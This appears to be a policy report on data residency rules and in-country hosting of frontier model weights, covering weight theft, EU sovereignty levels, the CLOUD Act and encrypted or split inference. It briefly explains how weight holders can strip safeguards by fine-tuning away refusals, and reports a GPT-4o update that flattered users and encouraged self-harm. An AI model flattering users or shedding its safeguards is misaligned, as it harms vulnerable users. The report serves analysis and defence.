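# Data Residency, Sovereign Clouds and In-Country Copies of Frontier AI Models

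## Frontier model weights and the governments that want them hosted locally

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build the leading ones and run them in large data centres, and users in other countries reach them over the internet. Many governments would prefer the models that serve their citizens or agencies to run inside their own borders. Some want data residency, a requirement or promise to store data in a named country or region. Others care more about who operates the computers, which country's law applies, and whether the service would survive a dispute between countries. Cloud companies sell "sovereign clouds" to meet these demands. If the developer keeps the model secret, satisfying such a government usually means putting a complete copy of the model on that government's territory.

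### Weights and inference

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage of training as running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A further stage refines the model for use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, so a few ordinary hard drives could hold it.

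Inference means using a trained model to answer a request. The operator loads the weights from disk into the memory of a group of chips. Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chips use these and the weights to compute the answer one token at a time. The weights do not change during inference, so an exact copy on suitable hardware works as well as the original, and running it does not require the developer's training data or training budget.

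When a tax office uses a model to summarise a citizen's letter, it usually sends the letter through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs in a data centre that may be on another continent and returns the summary, so the tax office never handles the weights. The developer, or a cloud company acting for it, can log the request, block it, close the account or replace the model with a newer one overnight. If the model instead runs on hardware inside the country, the weights are copied to that hardware and the letter stays in the country. Who can then log requests, block them or switch off the model depends on who operates the hardware and what the contract allows.

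### Why developers keep weights secret

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret and offers only as a service or under controlled installation. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are old, but the gap between them explains the commercial reason for secrecy, because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference. Besides the weights, according to RAND, a thief needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation), and might work out the architecture from the weights.

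Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers guard against misuse partly with filters outside the model, which screen requests and answers, and partly by training the model to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither holds against someone who has the weights. That person can run the model without the filters. Removing the refusals takes more effort, but further training on enough examples of the unwanted behaviour, called fine-tuning, undoes the safeguards of any model. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned for this purpose. This evidence comes from models that anyone may download, but a thief with a closed model's weights would be in the same technical position, probably with a more capable model.

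The developer also cannot take a copy back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released to the public. Casper and colleagues note that users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. Leaked weights cannot be recalled either. By RAND's count, at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time had leaked by 2024.

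*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model's weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with the know-how behind the model, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND adds that the size of the weights file makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Running a frontier model on hardware inside a foreign state (an in-country deployment) gives up part of the benefit of keeping the weights concentrated, because the file sits in one more place, often with new people around it.

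None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. RAND observes that guarding a particular copy has no value once a model is public. Open-weight models matter to the dispute as an alternative to closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of them only several months behind the best closed ones.

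### Developer, cloud company, home state, host state

When a government hosts a closed model, the developer is the company, like OpenAI, that trained the model and controls its weights. A cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon Web Services (AWS) owns or manages the data centres, and Google is also a developer. The home state is the state whose law governs the developer, usually the United States. The host state is the state where the copy is located.

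The United States, as the home state, has mixed interests. In July 2025 the White House ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American hardware, models and security measures abroad. The government also restricts exports of advanced chips. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describes both policies and reports that the export controls have pushed other countries to look for their own capacity.

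### What "sovereign AI" means

Talk of sovereignty over technology predates the current AI models. China claimed sovereignty over the internet within its borders in a 2010 white paper, and Europe later made "digital sovereignty" a policy aim. The phrase "sovereign AI" spread largely because Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, promoted it. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every region and country needed to build its own sovereign AI. On an earnings call that month Nvidia described national computing infrastructure as a new priority for governments, and VentureBeat questioned whether this was a real need or a sales pitch. In February 2024 Huang told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country "needs to own the production of their own intelligence", as Caulfield put it in *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog. *The Commercial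 Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) identifies 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of specialised AI data centres by June 2026, along with 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme of national partnerships. By then governments had also launched their own schemes, including Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion.

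The term "sovereign AI" has come to be used more loosely. Nvidia's website, quoted in Inquirer's *Sovereign AI*, defined it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Companies now also use the term to sell a copy of somebody else's model in a local data centre, which falls well short of that definition. Tanner and colleagues' definition can cover both, since it treats AI sovereignty as a "spectrum of strategies" that aim to make a country better able to decide for itself how it deploys and uses critical AI infrastructure. They consider complete self-sufficiency infeasible for almost any country because the supply of minerals, chips, cloud services and models is so concentrated.

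Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the spectrum into a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and add up the scores with weights that express the government's priorities and sum to one:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

(These weights are policy priorities, not model weights.) The formula is a planning aid, useful here mostly for showing what local hosting achieves. Running a foreign closed model on domestic hardware can raise D and C, and also N if the developer adapts the model to the country, but it does much less for M. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's sovereignty offerings give customers local access to a model without letting them inspect or modify it. Whether that is enough depends on why the government wanted the model hosted locally.

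### Motives for local hosting

The most familiar reason governments want models hosted locally is to protect citizens' privacy. People type medical and financial details into AI systems, and every request to a foreign data centre sends those details abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) places control over such flows among the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty. It gives the recent example of South Korea, whose data protection authority investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data overseas without the required protections. A government with only this concern needs local storage and probably local inference, but it could accept a foreign company as the operator.

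Protection from foreign legal orders is harder to obtain because it depends on more than location. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. Singh and Sengupta point out that a localisation rule can keep data in the country while leaving a foreign firm free to access and manage it. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers if the companies disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still reaches the data. A government worried about foreign orders will therefore also consider the nationality of the data centre's operator.

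Continuity in a crisis is a separate problem. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control of an AI system, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to keep it running. Governments have some reason to worry about operational sovereignty. Kazakhstan waited longer than planned for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips. Tanner and colleagues write that tariff threats and talk of military force over Greenland have made even close allies of the United States less sure of American technology. A local data centre that needs regular permission from abroad is of little use to a government that fears being cut off. Such a government wants a copy of the model that would keep working without a connection abroad, which is also the kind of copy a developer can control least.

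Defence users want both continuity and secrecy. An army that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud risks intelligence leaks or remote interference, and Tanner and colleagues extend the concern to power grids and emergency services. In response, cloud companies offer disconnected deployments, which have no network link to the developer or the cloud company. AWS has built infrastructure of this general type for British intelligence agencies. Many such sites are classified, and Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated they really are, so outsiders can say little about how well they meet the need.

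Industrial policy is a weaker reason for hosting secret weights locally than its prominence in national strategies might suggest. Governments do not want their countries to be mere consumers of foreign AI, and they hope that domestic data centres will bring investment, skilled work and new firms. This hope has some support, since Meinhardt and colleagues found that many of the commercial initiatives gave local developers their first real access to advanced chips. But a data centre that rents out chips and runs open-weight models could serve the same purpose. Tanner and colleagues also warn that sovereign projects can become protectionist or leave the public paying for underused facilities.

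Language and culture affect which model a government might want to host. Bengio and colleagues report that performance tends to decline in languages with less training data than English. Some complaints are political. South Korea regards the Dokdo islands as its own, and when GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed with Japan, the answer helped prompt Korean efforts to build national models. Singapore developed its SEA-LION models partly to avoid what their developers saw as a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan wanted its TAIDE model as a counterweight to Chinese ones. None of this requires local hardware. A developer could adapt a model to Korean usage and serve it from Oregon, but a government that distrusts a foreign model's answers may also distrust a foreign data centre.

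Some governments have less defensible reasons for wanting models hosted locally. Tanner and colleagues caution that governments can use the language of sovereignty to hide surveillance and censorship. A state that controls the site where its citizens' requests arrive is well placed to do both.

### How many copies, and on what terms

If a developer agrees to host a closed model abroad, the added danger depends first on how many copies of the weights this creates. One country may want a second site in case the first fails, each site may keep backups, and a concession to one government makes it awkward to refuse the next. The danger also depends on the security terms for each copy: who may enter the building, who holds the encryption keys, which government can give orders to the staff, and whether the developer can withdraw the model later. A host can store the weights without being able to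 read them. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full file, so a site can run it behind interfaces that resist copying. That protection is much less certain when the host state physically possesses the machines.

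## What rules on data residency, local processing and sovereignty demand

Very few laws require a developer to place its weights in a particular country. The rules behind the demand for local models concern personal data, cloud services or public purchasing, and several predate frontier models. When a local copy is necessary, it is because of what a rule requires of the service around the model. Officials and vendors tend to call all such requirements "data residency" or "sovereignty", even though they differ greatly in what a developer has to hand over.

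### Five demands

A government may want data stored in the country, data processed in the country, a service run by local staff, immunity from foreign law, or continuity, meaning that the service keeps running if the foreign supplier leaves.

Local storage is the easiest requirement to meet. A tax office can keep its records on a domestic disk, send one page to a model abroad and file the answer at home, so a storage rule alone does not require a local copy of the model. But developers commonly keep requests for a while to detect misuse, and if the rule permits storage only at home, logs held abroad break it unless the developer deletes them or moves them into the country.

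A local-processing rule also covers computation, so a closed model can comply only if a copy of its weights is inside the permitted territory. The size of that territory affects how many sites the developer needs. Most of the EU rules below allow processing anywhere in the Union, so one site in Sweden could in principle serve all 27 member states. If each state required processing within its own borders, the developer would need 27 sites.

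Staffing rules restrict who may administer the machines, by residence, citizenship or security clearance. In practice, governments attach these rules to location rules, which puts local people in charge of a copy that the location rule has already brought into the country. A staffing rule alone would not require a domestic copy of the weights, since a country could in theory send its own cleared staff to run a site abroad.

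Immunity from foreign law depends more on who runs the machines than on where they are, and a provider with no American ties could offer it from a third country. For an American closed model, the developer would have to license the weights to an operator beyond the reach of American legal orders, so another company would hold the copy abroad. Encryption helps only partly. If only the customer holds the keys, a cloud company cannot read the stored files, but a model ordinarily has to work on readable text.

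If a government insists on keeping the same closed model, continuity requires a copy that runs without permission from abroad. A government that will accept a different model can instead prepare a tested plan for switching to another supplier or to an open-weight model, so no secret weights need to enter the country.

### General data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It contains no general duty to keep data in Europe. Its fifth chapter lets personal data leave by several routes. Data can go to a destination covered by an adequacy decision, which is a European Commission finding that the destination protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without such a decision, the sender and recipient can adopt approved safeguards, usually standard contract clauses,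 or rely on a few narrow exceptions. A doctor who types a patient's name into a model hosted in Virginia transfers personal data, and the transfer is lawful if one of these routes covers it and the hospital meets its other duties.

The main route for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 adequacy decision that covers American companies that sign up to its principles. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, treats the framework as current law but adds that it "does not remove sovereignty concerns" about dependence on foreign providers. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a cautious legal department may choose European processing even though the law does not require it. Some of the demand for residency probably comes from this caution.

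India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, similarly allows transfers abroad except to countries that the government restricts.

### Rules for particular sectors and buyers

Stricter location rules usually cover one kind of data or one kind of buyer. In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store all data about the payments they handle only in India, with an exception for the foreign leg of an international payment. In 2019 it clarified that they could process payments abroad, as long as they deleted the data there and brought it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. The rule binds private companies and restricts almost nothing but storage, so a foreign model can serve them from abroad if no data remains there.

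Australia went further for a narrower set of data. Section 77 of the My Health Records Act 2012 forbids the operators of the national health record system from holding or processing records outside the country. If they wanted a frontier model to summarise the records, it would have to run in Australia. The section does not cover every note a hospital writes for its own use.

A cloud company that sells to public bodies in South Korea needs a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, which requires it to keep its systems, backups and data in the country. In 2023 the government divided the programme into three tiers and relaxed the requirements for the lowest, which allowed foreign companies to qualify. Microsoft, Google and Amazon obtained lowest-tier certificates in 2024 and 2025. Private Korean companies can buy uncertified services.

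China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data on the mainland. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, adds that foreign cloud companies cannot operate there directly and must license their technology to Chinese-owned joint ventures. An American developer that complied with both rules would be giving its model weights to a Chinese operator.

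Regulators can also require firms to plan for losing a service without restricting where it runs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires exit strategies for services that support critical functions. Contracts must name the countries where the supplier processes data. The Act lets a bank use a model hosted in Oregon, provided the bank knows where the model is hosted and has a plan for operating without it.

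### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft fought the warrant, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in the prosecutors' favour with the CLOUD Act. The Act applies to any communications or cloud provider under American jurisdiction and to all data in the provider's "possession, custody, or control". Investigators still need a warrant or another form of legal process. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not in itself a valid ground for handing over personal data. The United States and the EU have tried to negotiate an agreement on such requests, but Whyman found no result by December 2025.

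Actual disclosures may be rare. Whyman cites the Justice Department's policy of seeking data from the customer before the cloud company, and Amazon's statement that no American request has led it to disclose business or government content stored outside the United States. But a defence ministry worries about the rare case, and neither the policy nor Amazon's record binds a later administration.

The test of "control" also makes nationality an imperfect guide. A European cloud company with an American subsidiary might receive an order through that subsidiary. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would therefore require providers at the three higher levels of its scheme to separate the European parent legally, technically and organisationally from any subsidiary abroad.

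The CLOUD Act covers disclosure of data, so an American order to stop serving a customer would rest on other law, such as sanctions or export controls. A government can therefore protect itself against disclosure, for instance by holding its own encryption keys, and still lose the service. Whyman describes the political shock in Europe in May 2025 over the suspension of a Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

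### France's SecNumCloud

France makes immunity from foreign law a condition of SecNumCloud, a certificate that its national cybersecurity agency issues to cloud services. Version 3.2 of the requirements, from 2022, demands storage and processing in the EU and limits foreign ownership. According to the US Trade Representative, quoted by Whyman, government agencies and commercial entities considered critical must use certified vendors for highly sensitive data, and a vendor must be at least 61 percent EU-owned and "immune" from non-EU laws. The Trade Representative regards the rule as a trade barrier, so its account is not neutral, but the commercial response confirms that the requirement is strict. Google and Microsoft licensed their technology to French-controlled ventures, Google to S3NS with Thales and Microsoft to Bleu with Capgemini and Orange. A closed model inside such a service would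 have to run on machines that the French-controlled company operates.

France tried to write similar conditions into a European certificate for cloud services, but failed. Whyman cites a think-tank estimate that the conditions would have cost the EU between €29 billion and €610 billion a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The EU had still not adopted the certificate in June 2026.

### The EU Cloud Sovereignty Framework

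The European Commission then applied the idea to its own purchases. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, first presented in October 2025, set the criteria for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. Evaluators rated each bidder from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full digital sovereignty) on eight objectives, including legal exposure, data and AI, operations and supply chain. A bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, so excellent data protection cannot offset a weak legal position. A separate numerical score ranked the bidders that reached the required minimum, SEAL-2. In April 2026 the Commission awarded the €180 million contract to four providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. The framework was binding for bidders in that tender, but other public buyers can choose whether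 to adopt it.

At SEAL-2, the customer controls the encryption and location of its data, and the service must keep running after a break with its foreign technology supplier, though without further updates or security patches. Some expertise may come from outside the EU. An American model could fit this level if a copy ran in Europe and continued to work after such a break. SEAL-3 requires that non-EU law cannot apply at all, and for the data and AI objective the European Commission specifies AI designed in the EU. A copy of an American model in Paris would not meet that condition, no matter how well its operator protected it. Strict sovereignty rules can therefore reduce the number of copies of foreign models in a country by excluding those models.

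SEAL-4 allows no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU. The Commission concedes that this level is not relevant today, because Europe relies on foreign chips and hardware.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Act would write similar tiers into law for public buyers across the EU. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November 2026, still lists it as a proposal. Parliament and the member states can change it, and as drafted it would not apply until a year after it enters into force.

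Under the draft, member states would assess which public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, health and energy. Bodies that carry out those activities could buy only cloud services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the assessment, and would have at most 12 months to switch if their current service fell short. Other public bodies would need a level 1 service. A buyer could depart from these rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out assessments voluntarily, but the Commission would gain the power to make the assessments mandatory and to prescribe measures.

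The annexes set these main conditions for providers:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and processing | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU, with no exception for sensitive data |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, under controls | Staff and support in the EU; EU citizens if the buyer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
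| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, if safeguards prevent foreign access to data | Barred, except for approved countries | Barred |
| Continuity | Support from outside the EU must not compromise the provider's autonomy | Safeguards against foreign disruption; migration plan for foreign software | Migration plan for foreign software | No foreign control over the development of software |

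Even level 1 would require local processing. If a town hall bought a model as a cloud service, its requests and the model's weights would have to stay in the EU by default. At the higher levels, auditors would ask for the street address of every primary, backup, disaster-recovery and log storage site, and would check that no data, even encrypted, leave without the buyer's approval.

Providers from approved countries can qualify for Level 3. To be approved, a country must have an adequacy decision, an open market, and no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. On a plain reading, the United States would struggle to meet the sanctions condition, so Level 2 is probably the highest level that a cloud run by an American company could reach.

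A European company that runs an American model is in a less certain position. The annexes cover software but not hardware, so American chips are no obstacle. It is unclear whether weights count as software, because the annexes rely on an EU definition that refers to computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. If weights count, level 4 would exclude an American closed model, because its developer controls how it evolves. Levels 2 and 3 would allow the model, but the operator would have to block any remote feature that could disrupt the service.

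*Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, a response from CISPE, the trade association of European cloud companies, identifies another gap. A European intermediary could hold the contract, pass the checks itself and resell a foreign-controlled service at level 2, 3 or 4, provided the foreign supplier has no direct access to sensitive data. A developer that delivers model weights and never sees a request looks much like such a supplier. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) expect the Act to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. Critics outside the EU call the proposal discriminatory. Both complaints could turn out to be right, since the Act may exclude American operators from the most sensitive work while leaving that work dependent on their technology.

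### Three cases

A public hospital in Germany might use an American model in an American cloud company's Frankfurt region, a group of data centres that customers can select by location. Storage and processing are local as long as the contract stops the company from sending requests elsewhere when Frankfurt is busy, so the weights are in Germany too. This makes the GDPR easier to satisfy, although it might also have permitted processing in Virginia. The hospital gains much less on the other demands, because engineers abroad may support the service, and the company is still subject to the CLOUD Act and can still close the account. If the proposed Act became law, the region could plausibly reach level 1, and level 2 with added safeguards. Whether that was enough would depend on Germany's risk assessment.

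A ministry is better protected if its cleared officials run an American model on machines in its own building, with no link to the supplier. Storage, processing and staff are then all local. The CLOUD Act has little effect, because the American company cannot disclose users' requests that it never receives or controls. The model also keeps working after a dispute, provided that no licence check stops it, but it gradually goes out of date and its software stops receiving security patches. Under the Commission's framework, this system would still fall short of SEAL-3 because the model was not designed in the EU, though the ministry might reasonably care more about being disconnected than about the rating.

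The third case is an Indian bank that keeps its payment records in Mumbai and uses a model in Singapore to sort disputed card charges. The central bank's clarification allows processing abroad and lets staff handling disputes consult the records held in India. The bank can therefore comply without a local copy of the model, as long as the developer keeps no payment data in its logs. But the bank has no protection against losing access to the model, and its requests are exposed to the laws of Singapore and the developer's home state. If the central bank extended its storage order to processing, the bank would need a local copy or a different model.

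### Whether governments "increasingly require" local models

There is little evidence that laws in force increasingly require local models, though companies and commentators often write as if they do. The GDPR and India's general law allow transfers, the Indian payments order concerns storage, and the Australian ban on foreign processing covers a single record system. None of them mentions model weights. Tanner and colleagues observe that other countries have modelled localised-storage rules on the Chinese and European examples, which is evidence of a trend in storage law but not much evidence about where models must run. The US Trade Representative's 2025 list of trade barriers includes complaints about the treatment of American cloud companies in 15 countries and the EU. The list shows how common such restrictions are, but it covers only American complaints from one year and combines many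 kinds of rule.

Public purchasing supports the claim better. Korea's certificate, SecNumCloud and the Commission's tender all make location a condition of sale for certain customers, and the proposed Act would go furthest, extending local processing to nearly all public bodies in the EU. Governments buy enough for these conditions to shape what companies build, but they apply only to sales to the state and have exceptions.

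Political statements go well beyond both. At the launch of the proposed Act, its sponsors said they wanted the "most critical and most sensitive data" stored in Europe, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, although the draft also covers processing, staff and ownership. In November 2026, members of the European Parliament called for greater European control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Dutch parliament has passed motions for a national cloud. Such statements may foreshadow rules, but a developer that ships weights because of them is taking a commercial risk.

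Some governments choose to keep data abroad. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine dropped its localisation rules and moved most government computing out of the country. By Whyman's account, the transfer included ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. Ukraine did this to secure continuity, which governments now asking for local models also want. Estonia and Monaco keep backups in Luxembourg in "data embassies", sites on foreign soil where the owner retains full legal control.

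## Why a local-processing rule brings the model weights into the country

A local-processing rule can bring a closed model's weights across the border even though it concerns only data. The argument has four steps:

1. The rule forbids readable data to leave the country.
2. Inference combines the data with the weights on the same chips.
3. No practical method lets the data and the weights stay in different countries.
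4. So the weights must come to the data.

It applies only if the customer insists on a particular closed model.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a clerk in Canberra asks a model to summarise a patient's health record. Encryption protects the record on its way to the data centre, but a server there decrypts it before the model starts work. The next steps are much the same in all the leading language models, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table that is part of the model's weights. In Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that researchers often use for experiments, each list has 4,096 numbers.

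This list, x, then passes through 32 layers of calculation. Each layer multiplies it by three large blocks of weights:

q = x·W_Q, k = x·W_K, v = x·W_V

The model compares the q of the current token with the k of every token so far, and the results determine how much of each token's v it blends in. This is how the word "she" in the record picks up information about the patient. Further blocks of weights transform the blend before it goes to the next layer. After the last layer, one more block gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again for the next one. When the summary is complete, the server encrypts it and sends it back.

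Each layer therefore combines numbers computed from the record with the model's weights, and the chips keep the k and v lists in memory until the reply is finished. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so its weights are split across several, and each of those chips also receives numbers computed from the record. A developer would gain little by sending the weights in for each request and deleting them afterwards, because a usable copy would still pass through machines in the host country.

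### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. A hospital would encrypt the record and keep the key, the developer's server abroad would run the model on the encrypted numbers, and the hospital would decrypt the reply. The weights would stay with the developer, and no readable data would leave the country. (Some chips can hide data from the data centre's operator, but they decrypt it to do the calculation, so readable data would still be abroad.)

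Homomorphic encryption is slow. The server can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before it has to run a slow refresh step, and any operation other than addition or multiplication needs a long approximation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds to read a prompt of 128 tokens, about 100 words, on one Nvidia H100 chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Writing takes far longer than reading because the model has to run again for every token. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per token on an older chip, the A100, with 512 tokens of text already in memory, and 6.8 minutes with about 8,000. At the faster rate, a 200-token summary would take more than 17 hours. Without encryption, the same chip can write dozens of tokens a second, which is more than ten thousand times as fast. Llama-3-8B is also much smaller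 than a frontier model.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for the same model, but a re-implementation of its method in *ROSETTA* took 8.2 minutes. Even at 100 seconds, the summary would take five and a half hours.

Secure multi-party computation, a related technique, splits the data into shares that mean nothing on their own, and several computers work on the shares together. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for hosted models, cites a time of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights). Most of the tests it covers use much smaller models.

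One exception is the encrypted system described in *CipherGenome* (2026), which processed 1,024 tokens in 5.03 seconds, against 1.33 seconds without protection. But it runs a specialised model for genomes, and the test used a single pair of chips, with no link between countries. General methods are also improving quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, on encrypted data 24.5 times as fast as a 2025 system had. Closing the gap for Llama-3-8B alone would take roughly three more gains of that size.

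### Splitting the layers between two countries

A hospital could instead run the first few layers locally and send only the numbers output by the last of them to the developer, which would run the remaining layers abroad. Some weights would still enter the country, but too few to run the model. The speed is tolerable, since Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, got about 9 tokens a second from a 7-billion-parameter model over a link with an 80-millisecond round trip, which is faster than most people read.

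Anyone with the right weights can turn the intermediate results back into text, even though they look meaningless. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts produce different internal states, so each set of states corresponds to exactly one text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the proof holds under certain conditions and that the hard part is finding the text efficiently.

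Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, recovered users' prompts with a fairly simple attack. It runs random lists of numbers through the local layers, compares the output with what the user sent, and adjusts the lists until the two match. It then replaces each list with the token whose entry in the model's table is nearest. Across ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, the attack recovered 92 to 99.9 percent of the tokens in the prompts, which included patients' questions to doctors.

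The attack requires the weights of the local layers, which a developer has because it trained them. Cunningham's recovery rates are lower, at about 59 percent with two local layers at the start and 35 percent with eight, but they assume that the remote side does not have those layers. Recovery also varies with the type of text. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, recovered every token of artificial clinical notes written from templates, but only about 65 percent of computer code. Much government paperwork also follows templates. Running the last layers locally as well does not reliably protect the reply, since Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, reconstructed both prompts and replies from models split this way.

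Researchers have tried to scramble the intermediate results before they leave. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine such defences in *DeepInvert* and recovered 73.5 percent of the tokens from a leading one, compared with 26.2 percent for the best earlier attack. They found that scrambling strong enough to resist the attack also ruined the answers in tasks that involve writing text.

Lin and colleagues offer the best counterexample to premise 3. In their method, the customer secretly reorders the model's vocabulary, rewrites the weights to match, adds some noise, and sends the altered model to a cloud company, which then sees only scrambled prompts and replies. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, the method ran at about normal speed and lost at most 3.5 percent in accuracy, and known attacks recovered fewer than 5 percent of tokens. Huang and colleagues did not attack this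 method, so it may prove weaker than these results suggest. But the customer needs the original weights to rewrite them, which is possible with an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model would first have to give the customer its weights, which is what it wanted to avoid.

### Removing identifying details

If a rule covers only personal data, the hospital could remove names, addresses and numbers and send the rest abroad, with little loss in the usefulness of the answers. *Say Something Else* (2026) found that replacing details with invented ones preserved 98.5 percent of a model's usefulness, while deleting them preserved 86.6 percent.

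The protection is patchy, however. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao et al., 2026) tested eight tools on artificial Malaysian transcripts of medical consultations, meetings and chatbot conversations by having an AI model try to identify the people in the output. The best tools still left 23 percent identifiable. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 39 percent in Malaysian English and 63 percent in Malay. The best results came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a closed model, so a hospital that wanted to anonymize records with it before sending them abroad would need a local copy of its weights.

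An attacker with web search can do more. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) masked names and similar details in a sample of interview transcripts whose subjects AI models had been able to name. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of the transcripts, though these subjects had public profiles and are easier to find than an ordinary patient. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial in which such details were replaced with invented ones in 100 messages, and an AI model recovered none of the originals. However, the trial tested recovery of those details, and a person can be recognisable without them.

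Removing identifying details works for many routine questions, such as how to word a letter about a late tax return, but not for tasks that depend on those details, such as checking whether two records belong to the same patient. An agency could therefore send some requests abroad but would still need a local model for the rest.

### Legal ways round the border

The legal premise is weaker than the technical ones, because most data laws let readable data leave the country on some terms. While the EU-US adequacy decision stands, a developer that has joined the Data Privacy Framework can serve a German company from Virginia without moving any weights. The decision does not override a contract or purchasing rule that requires local processing. If a court struck down the decision, as happened to its predecessors, the developer might have to open a European site at short notice.

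Regional processing still puts the weights outside the United States, but at fewer sites, and the developer can choose the member state where it expects the best security. Governments worried about privacy lose little by accepting regional processing. A government that fears being cut off has more reason to object, because a neighbour would control the machines.

Another possible workaround is a data embassy, a site abroad where the data owner's law applies. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, set one up in Luxembourg to keep copies of its main state registers safe in case of an attack or occupation, not to run AI. Under a treaty signed in 2017, Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure of the data.

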